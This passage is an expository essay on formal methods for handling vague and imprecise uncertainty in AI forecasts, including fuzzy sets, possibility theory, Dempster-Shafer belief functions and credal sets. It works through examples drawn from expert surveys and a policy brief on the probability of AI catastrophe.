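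Zadeh's rule for "and" is harder to defend if grades are shares of readers. At 50 per cent, the rule gives "transformative and not transformative" a grade of 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.6, but none of the ten readers would say both. Someone who believes in degrees of truth can reply that a borderline case is partly both. A forecaster who got the grades from a poll should instead count the readers who would say both.

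### How far wording moves forecasts about AI

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability in 2047 for the first and in 2116 for the second. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Given the progress since then, these dates are mainly of interest for the gap between them.

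Borderline cases cannot explain most of a 69-year gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Both definitions included the vague phrase "better and more cheaply", and both concerned what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first gave dates for particular occupations, which may have made them think about the jobs hardest to automate. Vagueness may still account for part of the gap, for instance if some researchers thought that being a surgeon includes having patients' trust and others did not.

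A fuzzy set could represent that disagreement about the word "surgeon", but it could not reconcile two contradictory forecasts. The effect of vagueness is clearer in the case of the forecaster whose probability for an event by 2040 was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how one read the question.

### Rough knowledge of a definite quantity

If progress is fast, the government's loss will have a definite value, although nobody knows it yet. Zadeh showed how to turn grades for a word into grades for such a quantity. Suppose all we know about John is that he is young. The age of 28 fits "young" to a grade of about 0.7, so the possibility that John is 28 is also about 0.7. John has one exact age, and the 0.7 describes our knowledge of it.

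Possibility differs from probability. In another of Zadeh's examples, Hans could easily eat three eggs for breakfast but seldom does, so eating three has a possibility of 1 and a probability of 0.1. Eating one, two or four eggs also has a possibility of 1. Possibilities, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to 1, but at least one value must have a possibility of 1 because some value has to be compatible with what we know.

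A triangular fuzzy number is a simple possibility distribution with a lowest value, a most plausible value and a highest value. Suppose the economist gives 20, 40 and 80 for the loss. Possibility rises linearly from 0 at 20 to 1 at 40, then falls linearly to 0 at 80. A loss of 35 has a possibility of 15/20 = 0.75, and a loss of 60 has 0.5. The alpha-cut is the set of values whose possibility is at least alpha. For this loss, the 0.5-cut runs from 30 to 60.

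An event's possibility is the highest grade of any value inside it, and its necessity is one minus the highest grade of any value outside it. A loss above 50 has a possibility of 0.75. Its necessity is 0, because 40 lies outside that range and has a grade of 1. A loss above 25 has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.75. If the economist knew only that the loss would be between 0 and 400, every value in that range would have a grade of 1. A loss above 50 and a loss below 50 would then each have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

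The extension principle extends these grades from the inputs of a calculation to its result. Each combination of inputs gets the lowest grade among its members, and each result gets the highest grade among the combinations that produce it. For a result z = f(x, y), π(z) = max min(π(x), π(y)), where the maximum covers all pairs x, y that produce z. For ordinary arithmetic, the planner can take the alpha-cut of each input, find the lowest and highest results, and repeat this for several values of alpha.

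Suppose the cost of preparing is also rough, with 8, 10 and 18 as its lowest, most plausible and highest values. Preparing cuts the loss to a quarter, so when progress is fast the government saves three-quarters of the loss, less the cost of preparing:

| Alpha | Loss without preparation | Cost of preparing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 to 60 | 9 to 14 | 8.5 to 36 |
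| Just above 0 | 20 to 80 | 8 to 18 | −3 to 52 |

The lower end of the saving crosses zero at an alpha of 0.13, so the possibility that preparing does not pay is 0.13 and the necessity that it does is 0.87.

The planner has to apply the principle to the whole formula. Working out the total cost of preparing separately would give a range of 13 to 38, and subtracting this from a loss of 20 to 80 would give a saving between −18 and 67. That range is too wide because its ends assume one loss if the government waits and a different loss if it prepares.

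The 0.87 is easiest to interpret as a bound on a probability. According to *Quantitative possibility theory*, a page by IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, an event's possibility is an upper bound on its probability, and its necessity is a lower bound. *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation* (Baudrit and Dubois, 2005) shows how an expert could supply such bounds as nested ranges. The economist might be certain that the loss will be between 20 and 80, and give a probability of at least 0.5 that it will be between 30 and 60. Values in the inner range then get a possibility of 1, values only in the outer range get 0.5, and all others get 0. With many more ranges, the steps can approach a smooth curve such as the triangle.

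On this interpretation, each alpha-cut contains the true value with probability at least 1 − alpha. Others can then test the economist's grades, because over many such estimates the true value should fall within the 0.5-cut at least half the time. Many probability distributions satisfy the same bounds, so each possibility distribution represents a set of them.

These bounds may fail when a calculation combines several rough estimates. Baudrit and Dubois warn that the extension principle uses the same alpha for every input, which assumes a strong link between the sources of information. In the example, the probability that preparing does not pay is at most 0.04 if the loss and the cost are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the probability could be as high as 0.2, so the 0.13 from the extension principle is not a safe upper limit.

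Planners sometimes want to turn a fuzzy estimate back into a single number. Shi, in *A Fuzzy Model of Scenario Planning Based on the Credibility Theory*, uses a weighted average that counts the middle value twice, which would turn 20, 40 and 80 into 45. This average hides the spread that the three figures were meant to show. In the same method, experts use triangular fuzzy numbers to rate how well pairs of outcomes fit together, and planners discard scenarios whose parts conflict. Shi had not tested the method.

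### Trees with a possibility on every branch

Planners who have only possibilities can use them in place of probabilities on the chance branches of a decision tree. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez, 2012) shows how to solve such a tree by working back from the tips. The possibility of a path is the smallest possibility along it. When several paths lead to results of the same value, that value gets the largest of their possibilities.

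The planner also needs a rule for comparing options. A cautious planner can score an option by taking, for each result, the larger of its value and one minus its possibility, then using the smallest of these figures. A bad result then counts fully if it is entirely possible and hardly at all if nearly impossible. An optimistic planner takes the smaller of each result's value and its possibility, then uses the largest of these figures as the score.

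Suppose the government rates results from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and gives fast progress a possibility of 1 and slow progress 0.7. Preparing leads to a result of 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. Waiting leads to 0.9 if progress is slow. If progress is fast, a government that has waited can either start an emergency programme or do nothing, which leads to a result of 0.2. The programme may work, with a possibility of 1 and a result of 0.5, or fail, with a possibility of 0.4 and a result of 0.1.

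A cautious government starts with the later decision. For the emergency programme, the two larger figures are 0.5 and 0.6, so its score is 0.5, which beats 0.2 for doing nothing. The government can now treat waiting as an option with three results:

- a result of 0.5 with a possibility of 1
- a result of 0.1 with a possibility of 0.4
- a result of 0.9 with a possibility of 0.7

The larger figures are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so waiting scores 0.5. Preparing scores 0.6, so the cautious government prepares. An optimistic government would give both options 0.7 and have no reason to prefer either.

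The scores only rank the options. The government could replace the numbers with words from "dreadful" to "excellent", in the same order, and reach the same decision. This is useful if nobody can justify more than a ranking. But the government cannot use ranks to work out how much better preparing is, or what it should pay for a better forecast, as the walker could for the newspaper.

With ranks, a gain in one branch also cannot make up for a loss in another. Suppose waiting led to 0.6 if progress was fast and 1 if it was slow. Waiting would never be worse than preparing and would sometimes be better, but the cautious rule would score both at 0.6.

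Both rules also require comparing values with possibilities. The government has to decide, for example, whether the value of a result matches the certainty of an event, and any answer seems hard to justify. Fargier and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this comparison by choosing the option more likely to do at least as well as the other. But under that rule, option A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C.

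If the values are proper numbers, a planner can restore trade-offs with a Choquet integral. This multiplies each increase in value by the necessity of getting at least that much, and adds up the products. Fargier and colleagues use two options to show what goes wrong:

| | Possibility of 0 | Possibility of middle value | Possibility of 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.2 | 0.5 (value 0.51) | 1 | 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.653 |
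| Option B | 0.1 | 0.6 (value 0.50) | 1 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.650 |

A planner who faces only this choice should take A. Now suppose the choice comes at the end of a branch with a possibility of 0.55, and the other branch almost certainly leads to a result of 1. No path through the choice can have a possibility above 0.55, so B's 0.6 drops to 0.55 and its score rises to 0.675, while A's stays at 0.653.

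The planner at the root of the tree should therefore intend to choose B, but backward induction would choose A. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large tree in a manageable time. The cautious and optimistic rules do not have this problem.

### Whether probability could do the same work

Some critics thought these methods unnecessary. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that probability could do anything the alternatives could, and do it better. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that fuzzy sets owed their appeal to a mistaken belief that probabilities must be frequencies. A vague boundary has no obvious frequency, but people can have degrees of belief about it. Cheeseman proposed describing a category by a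 typical member and grading each object by how likely its features would be if it belonged to the category. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman (1985) added that the two approaches represent things in the same way, and that probability assumes less where their calculations differ.

Cheeseman seems largely right about vague words. Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, say that fuzzy sets have been useful in control theory, pattern recognition and medical diagnosis. That usefulness does not rule out describing the same words with probability. Dubois and Prade, replying to Cheeseman in the late 1980s, accepted that vagueness is uncertainty about meaning. The 0.44 for "transformative" is an ordinary probability about what a reader will say.

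A forecaster can also use the grades to update probabilities in the ordinary way. Suppose a reader picked at random reports in 2030 that AI is transformative, and the forecaster has no other news. Multiplying each original probability by its grade and dividing by 0.44 gives the new probabilities. The 50 per cent outcome goes from 0.4 to 0.36, the 80 per cent outcome from 0.2 to 0.41 and the 95 per cent outcome from 0.1 to 0.23. A forecaster who had no probabilities to begin with could not do this, but Dubois and Prade show that the grades 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1 then become the possibilities of the four outcomes.

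Rough quantities are harder for a defender of precise probabilities to handle. Suppose the economist says only that the loss cannot exceed 100 and will "probably" be between 30 and 60, meaning a probability of at least 0.7. Cheeseman would apply the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits the evidence. This distribution spreads 0.7 evenly between 30 and 60, and 0.3 evenly over the other 70 units. The probability of a loss above 80 is then 0.3 × 20/70, or about 0.09. Dubois and Prade would give a possibility of 1 to losses between 30 and 60, and 0.3 to all others up to 100. The probability of a loss above 80 could then be anything from 0 to 0.3. The economist has given no reason to prefer 0.09 to any other figure in that range.

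Cheeseman would reply that a distinction is useful only if it affects a decision, and that ambiguous probabilities are a sign that somebody has not fully defined the problem. Defining it better is good advice when people can do so, but Dubois and Prade doubt that they always can. In their example, someone who knows nothing about a horse race might give a probability of 0.5 to horse number 4 winning and also 0.5 to an even-numbered horse winning. Together, these probabilities imply that no other even-numbered horse can win. The usual answer is to find out how many horses are running and give each the same probability. But a forecaster looking decades ahead often does not know all the possible outcomes, and dividing probability equally among those listed makes the forecast depend on how finely the list splits them.

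Dubois and Prade accept that an even spread may be a good basis for a decision, but they don't accept that it describes what the economist knows. The difference could matter if insurance against a loss above 80 is worth buying only when the probability of such a loss is more than 0.2. At 0.09, the government would not buy it. If the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, a cautious government might buy it, but it would need a rule for making decisions when the range includes values on both sides of 0.2.

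## Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance: belief functions

The economist who expected a loss "probably" between 30 and 60 was in effect placing a weight of 0.7 on that range and the other 0.3 on the whole range up to 100. Evidence theory lets a forecaster place weights on any set of outcomes in this way. The American statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book, so many people call it Dempster-Shafer theory. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, lists machine learning, reliability and risk analysis among its current uses.

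In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) applies the theory to the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)". Lohn argues that the uncertainty in such questions comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability does not show how much of each there is.

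### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

The forecaster first lists the possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen, and then divides a total weight of 1 among sets of these outcomes. The weight on a set is its mass. It measures the evidence that the truth lies somewhere in that set, without favouring any member of it. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, define two further quantities for any claim A:

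- Belief is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A: Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A.
- Plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap A: Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

The Belief that the economist's loss will exceed 80 is 0, and the Plausibility is 0.3. If all the mass is on single outcomes, Belief and Plausibility are equal and both are ordinary probabilities. If the sets with mass are nested, as the economist's are, Belief and Plausibility are the necessity and possibility of a possibility distribution.

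Lohn illustrates the definitions with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Suppose each unseen side is either starred or blank. The mass is 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on the set "star or blank". The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The chance of a star lies between these two figures, and the gap of 3/6 comes entirely from the unseen sides.

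### Triplets for AI catastrophe

For AI risk, Lohn uses two outcomes and writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there will not, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An expert who reports a single figure of 20 per cent could mean very different things. If the other 80 per cent is ignorance, the triplet is [0.2, 0, 0.8] and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 1. If it is evidence against catastrophe, the triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the Plausibility is 0.2. An analyst who considers the expert in the second case only 30 per cent reliable can discount that view by multiplying C and N by 0.3 and assigning the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The Plausibility of catastrophe rises to 0.76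 because the analyst has set aside most of the evidence against it.

A Plausibility near 1 can therefore come from strong evidence or from none. Someone who has never studied a risk has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and must give it a Plausibility of 1. Lohn expects the ignorance around AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that may lead to stronger policy. But a government that considered only Plausibility would treat every unexamined risk as equally alarming, so it needs to see the Belief as well.

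### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A puts catastrophe at 15 per cent and expert B at 20 per cent. To combine their estimates, the analyst multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and asks what would follow if both were right. If A's mass is on catastrophe and B's is on ignorance, the product counts as support for catastrophe. If one is on catastrophe and the other on no catastrophe, the product counts as conflict.

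| A's mass on | B's mass on | Product supports | Remainder is ignorance | Remainder is evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Catastrophe | Ignorance | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Ignorance | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Ignorance | Ignorance | Neither | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0 |
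| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Conflict | 0 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Conflict | 0 | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0 | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

If the remainder is ignorance, there is no conflict. Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, higher than either expert's figure, and its Plausibility is 1. Both experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so their evidence accumulates.

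If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this weight and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Lohn also combines the experts after discounting both to 30 per cent reliability. Their triplets are then [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], and the conflict is under 0.03, so the choice of rule hardly matters:

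| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

These results are correct, although the working in the brief's appendix has a few misprints. The belief values in the table vary about tenfold, and the largest part of that variation comes from the meaning of the remainder, which neither expert has stated. A survey that asks only for a probability cannot show what the remainder means.

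### When experts count as independent

Both rules multiply the experts' masses, which assumes that the experts are independent. This assumption is easiest to justify when the sources are witnesses who may be unreliable. In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock is 80 per cent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett is 75 per cent reliable and accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness provides no evidence either way, so the 20 per cent doubt about Mrs Peacock is not evidence that the colonel is innocent.

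If there was only one killer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards the weight on that possibility, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. This leaves weights of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 against Mustard, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 against Plum and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 on neither witness being reliable. The rule then divides these weights by their total, 0.4, which gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's. The division makes sense here because the jury has learned that one of the original possibilities did not happen.

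Shafer later generalized this argument using coded messages. Each sender picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and uses it to encode a true statement. The receiver doesn't know which codes the senders picked, so tries every combination. Some combinations turn the messages into statements that contradict each other. The receiver drops these and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Two pieces of evidence are independent if they resemble messages from senders who picked their codes independently. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, warns that it is often very hard to say whether real evidence resembles such coded messages.

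By this standard, two AI experts who have never spoken to each other may still be dependent, because an error in articles they have both read would mislead them both. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results. For the two experts' discounted triplets, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Belief now lies between the two experts' figures, because the analyst treats them as two readings of the same evidence.

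Lohn prefers this to ordinary averaging on the mistaken ground that the result of ordinary averaging depends on the order in which experts join the pool. In the brief's example with a third expert, ordinary averaging also gives the same answer in either order. The property Lohn names, external Bayesianity, means that analysts get the same result whether they pool the experts before or after everyone updates on new evidence.

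The 0.042 from Dempster's rule is also odd if both experts are estimating the same underlying chance. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule for this reason. In its example, two sources both report that a coin is biased, and the rule gives a much larger bias than either reported. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would not allow the combination at all, because they require that a single set of cases could have produced both reports without contradiction. Out of 100 possible futures, A marks 15 as catastrophes and B marks 20, so the experts must disagree about at least five. If each instead leaves the remaining futures open, the reports need not contradict each other and can be combined.

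Dempster's rule gives a sensible answer if 15 and 20 per cent describe the evidence itself and not the experts' final opinions. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows how to convert such evidence into a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times better the evidence fits one outcome than the other. The analyst multiplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence, by this ratio. Suppose the analyst starts with a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe:

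- If both remainders are ignorance, the ratio is 1 to 0.68 and the probability rises to 1.5 per cent.
- If both remainders are evidence against, the ratio is 0.03 to 0.68 and the probability falls to 0.04 per cent.
- If both experts also started at 1 per cent, and independent evidence raised them to 15 and 20 per cent, the two together should raise the analyst to 81 per cent.

Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042. That is true for someone who starts with even odds, for whom an expert's 15 per cent is evidence against catastrophe. But for someone who starts at 1 per cent, an expert who has independently reached 15 per cent has found strong evidence for catastrophe. Surveys of AI experts should therefore ask what each expert thought before seeing the evidence, or what new evidence each one has.

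### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Zadeh's (1984) *Book Review* of Shafer's work. In Sentz and Ferson's retelling, two doctors diagnose a patient. The first assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour as a possibility. The product of its two probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the Belief that the patient has a tumour is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

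*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the rule makes the tumour certain however small the two probabilities are, even if they are one in a million. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of 1, which leaves the diagnosis unresolved.

The rule's defenders can reply that the answer follows from what the doctors said. The first ruled out concussion completely and the second ruled out meningitis completely, so only the tumour is left. Bayes' theorem would give the same result. Real doctors are never that sure, and a little doubt greatly changes the answer. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

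*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this defence. It accepts that discounting helps when analysts use it fairly, but holds that the rule is still faulty when conflict remains high, and that no theory tells analysts beforehand when to trust the rule. This is a reasonable objection to using the rule automatically. The example is a weaker argument against an analyst who looks at the conflict first and discounts sources that claim to have ruled something out.

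The problem is more likely to arise in a scenario tree with many outcomes than in the brief, which lists only two. One forecaster might be nearly sure that AI progress will stall, and another nearly sure of rapid but peaceful change. If each gave 1 per cent to a war over AI and nothing to the outcome the other expected, Dempster's rule would give war 100 per cent. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results, that they disagree with each other and that none is always best. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming.

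### Turning Belief into a probability

Decision-makers still need a single probability to calculate an average cost. Lohn calculates it as C/(C + N), the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe. For the die this is 1/3, the share of stars among the seen sides. That would be a fair estimate if the unseen sides were probably similar.

Philippe Smets proposed a different rule, which he called pignistic, from the Latin for a bet. It divides ignorance equally among the outcomes, so with two outcomes the probability is C + I/2. For the die this is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, as if each unseen side had an even chance of having a star. A third method divides the Plausibility of a star by the sum of the Plausibilities of a star and a blank, which gives 4/6 ÷ (4/6 + 5/6) = 4/9.

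Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, although the second expert has almost no evidence. If an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, such as [0.2, 0, 0.8], the formula gives a probability of 1. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which is undefined. According to a footnote in the brief, ignorance works like an even prior, but that describes the third method. Under Pearl's conversion, someone who starts with even odds and sees the evidence about the die ends at 4/9, not 1/3.

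The choice of formula affects one of the brief's main examples. In a study of people who disagreed about AI risk, a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in their ignorance and evidence against it.

| | Triplet | C/(C + N) | Equal split | Plausibilities scaled to 1 |
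|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Sceptical group | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Concerned group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Splitting the ignorance equally shrinks the 250-fold gap between the groups to twofold. People who held these views and split their ignorance this way would not have reported 0.001 and 0.25. The triplets can therefore explain the actual disagreement only if forecasters leave their ignorance out when they state a probability, and Lohn offers no evidence that they do.

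The more general claim still holds, because other triplets with the same Belief fit an equal split. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499], an equal split would give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. But the sceptics' ignorance would then be only 0.001, compared with 0.5 in Lohn's version. The two reported probabilities therefore fit very different accounts of what each group thinks it knows. Lohn also notes that the groups' stated arguments suggest they did differ in Belief. The concerned group cited cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

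The formula also matters if analysts follow Lohn's suggestion of working out a triplet from a probability and one more answer. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.4. With C/(C + N), the triplet is [0.2, 0.6, 0.2]. With an equal split it is [0.1, 0.6, 0.3], which halves the expert's Belief. Analysts can avoid this discrepancy by asking directly how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe, which is among the brief's final recommendations to policymakers.

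As with the horse race, the result of splitting ignorance equally depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes. If the list divided "no catastrophe" into "serious harm" and "no serious harm", catastrophe would get a third of the ignorance instead of half, and the groups' probabilities of catastrophe would fall to 0.17 and 0.33. Oddly, discounting an expert can also raise the probability of catastrophe. The expert at [0.2, 0.8, 0] gives it a probability of 0.2, but at 30 per cent reliability an equal split between the two original outcomes raises this to 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41.

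If the evidence does not determine a probability, no formula can recover one from it. A forecaster who starts with a considered prior can combine it with the evidence, as Pearl does, and the result will depend explicitly on that prior. Without such a prior, the forecaster can leave Belief and Plausibility as they are, but then needs a decision rule that works with both.

### Pearl's criticism

Lohn's brief quotes Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as saying that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The brief leaves out the next sentence, in which Pearl argues that the available methods for turning this evidence into decisions cannot use that richness, and that likelihood ratios are a simpler alternative.

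Pearl's main objection is that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when a decision-maker usually wants the probability that the claim is true. Suppose Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, with heads for ham and tails for turkey, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has an even chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is 0 because neither heads nor tails would prove a win unless he knew which sandwich Mary had made. If he learns that it is ham, his Belief rises to 1/2, because heads would then prove a win. It also rises to 1/2 if he learns that it is turkey.

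A government that acted whenever its Belief in a danger passed 0.4 could make the same mistake. It might pay for a report that would raise its Belief to 0.5 whatever the report contained. The money would be wasted, because the government already knew it would act after reading the report.

Dempster's rule can also hide ignorance that nobody has resolved. In another of Pearl's examples, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer names either prisoner 2 or prisoner 3 as innocent, and never names the guilty one. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could name either, and nobody knows which the jailer prefers. Once the jailer names prisoner 2, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on that preference. Dempster's rule makes both Belief and Plausibility exactly 1/2, so a reader who took the gap between them as a measure of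 ignorance would conclude that there was none.

These examples limit what Belief can be used for, but the theory is still useful for recording testimony. Pearl observed that someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects listeners to become more confident in B, even if they started at 30 per cent. A triplet of [0.2, 0, 0.8] captures this, unlike a probability of 0.2. Pearl later wrote in an email discussion, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), that reading Belief as a "probability of necessity" had settled these difficulties and made clear where the theory would be useful.

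Lohn's stated aim in using Belief and Plausibility is to describe risks more clearly. Lohn does not argue that they will make forecasts more accurate. Experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and they have had more practice with probabilities. They might forecast better with Belief and Plausibility if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claims are true, as it can be with witnesses. Nobody can test this on AI catastrophes now, and Lohn hopes that nobody will ever be able to.

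The theory has a more practical limitation for scenario trees, where each branch's probability is conditional on the path leading to it. Suppose the probability of widespread unemployment is 0.9 if AI progress is fast and 0.7 if it is slow, and nobody can defend a probability for fast progress. The probability of unemployment must then be at least 0.7. Pearl shows that no belief function can represent this kind of information. The usual workaround assigns a mass of 0.9 to the claim "if progress is fast, there will be unemployment" and 0.7 to the equivalent claim for slow progress, then combines the two by Dempster's rule. The resulting Belief in unemployment is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below the minimum of 0.7.

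Adding detail makes the error worse. If the planner adds a branch for moderate progress with a probability of 0.8, Belief falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, although unemployment is still at least 70 per cent likely on every branch. A planner can use triplets to record what experts know about a single question, but needs another representation for the tree. The set of all probability distributions that fit the 0.9 and the 0.7 gives the right range for unemployment, from 0.7 to 0.9.

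## Sets of probabilities and choosing in stages

The range of 0.7 to 0.9 for unemployment comes from keeping every probability that fast progress might have. If that probability is p, the probability of unemployment is 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p), and p can be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting distributions, one for each value of p, form a credal set. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates by conditioning on it, and the committee drops any member who had thought the evidence impossible.

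The best-known example is an urn that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a player can bet on its colour:

| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can explain both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins under either bet. Both choices make sense for someone who compares bets by their lower probabilities, which are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

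According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments have found this pattern, although some suggest it is rarer than people think. The encyclopedia also gives a rival explanation. In ordinary life, anyone who offers a bet may know something the other side does not, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn.

### Different kinds of uncertainty in one form

Each way of representing uncertainty about an event or quantity in the earlier sections corresponds to a credal set:

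- A precise distribution is a set with one member.
- A possibility distribution is the set of all distributions that give no event a probability above its possibility.
- Belief and Plausibility, if they are bounds on a probability, define the set of all distributions that keep every event between the two.
- A probability box is the set of all distributions whose cumulative curves lie between two fixed curves. A cumulative curve gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value, or that an event has happened by each date.
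- Total ignorance is the set of all distributions. Every event that is neither certain nor impossible then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

The third of these interpretations was Dempster's. Baudrit and Dubois note that Shafer and Smets never included such a set in their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* adds that models that give each event an interval also fit this scheme, at least to some extent.

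Probability boxes suit AI timelines because a forecast of a date is already a cumulative curve. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts come from three people, who can serve as a committee. For an Automated Coder by January 2030, Lifland gave a probability of 0.5, Halstead 0.6 and Kokotajlo almost 0.9. The lower probability is therefore 0.5 and the upper is almost 0.9. Doing the same for every date produces two curves, which are the edges of the box.

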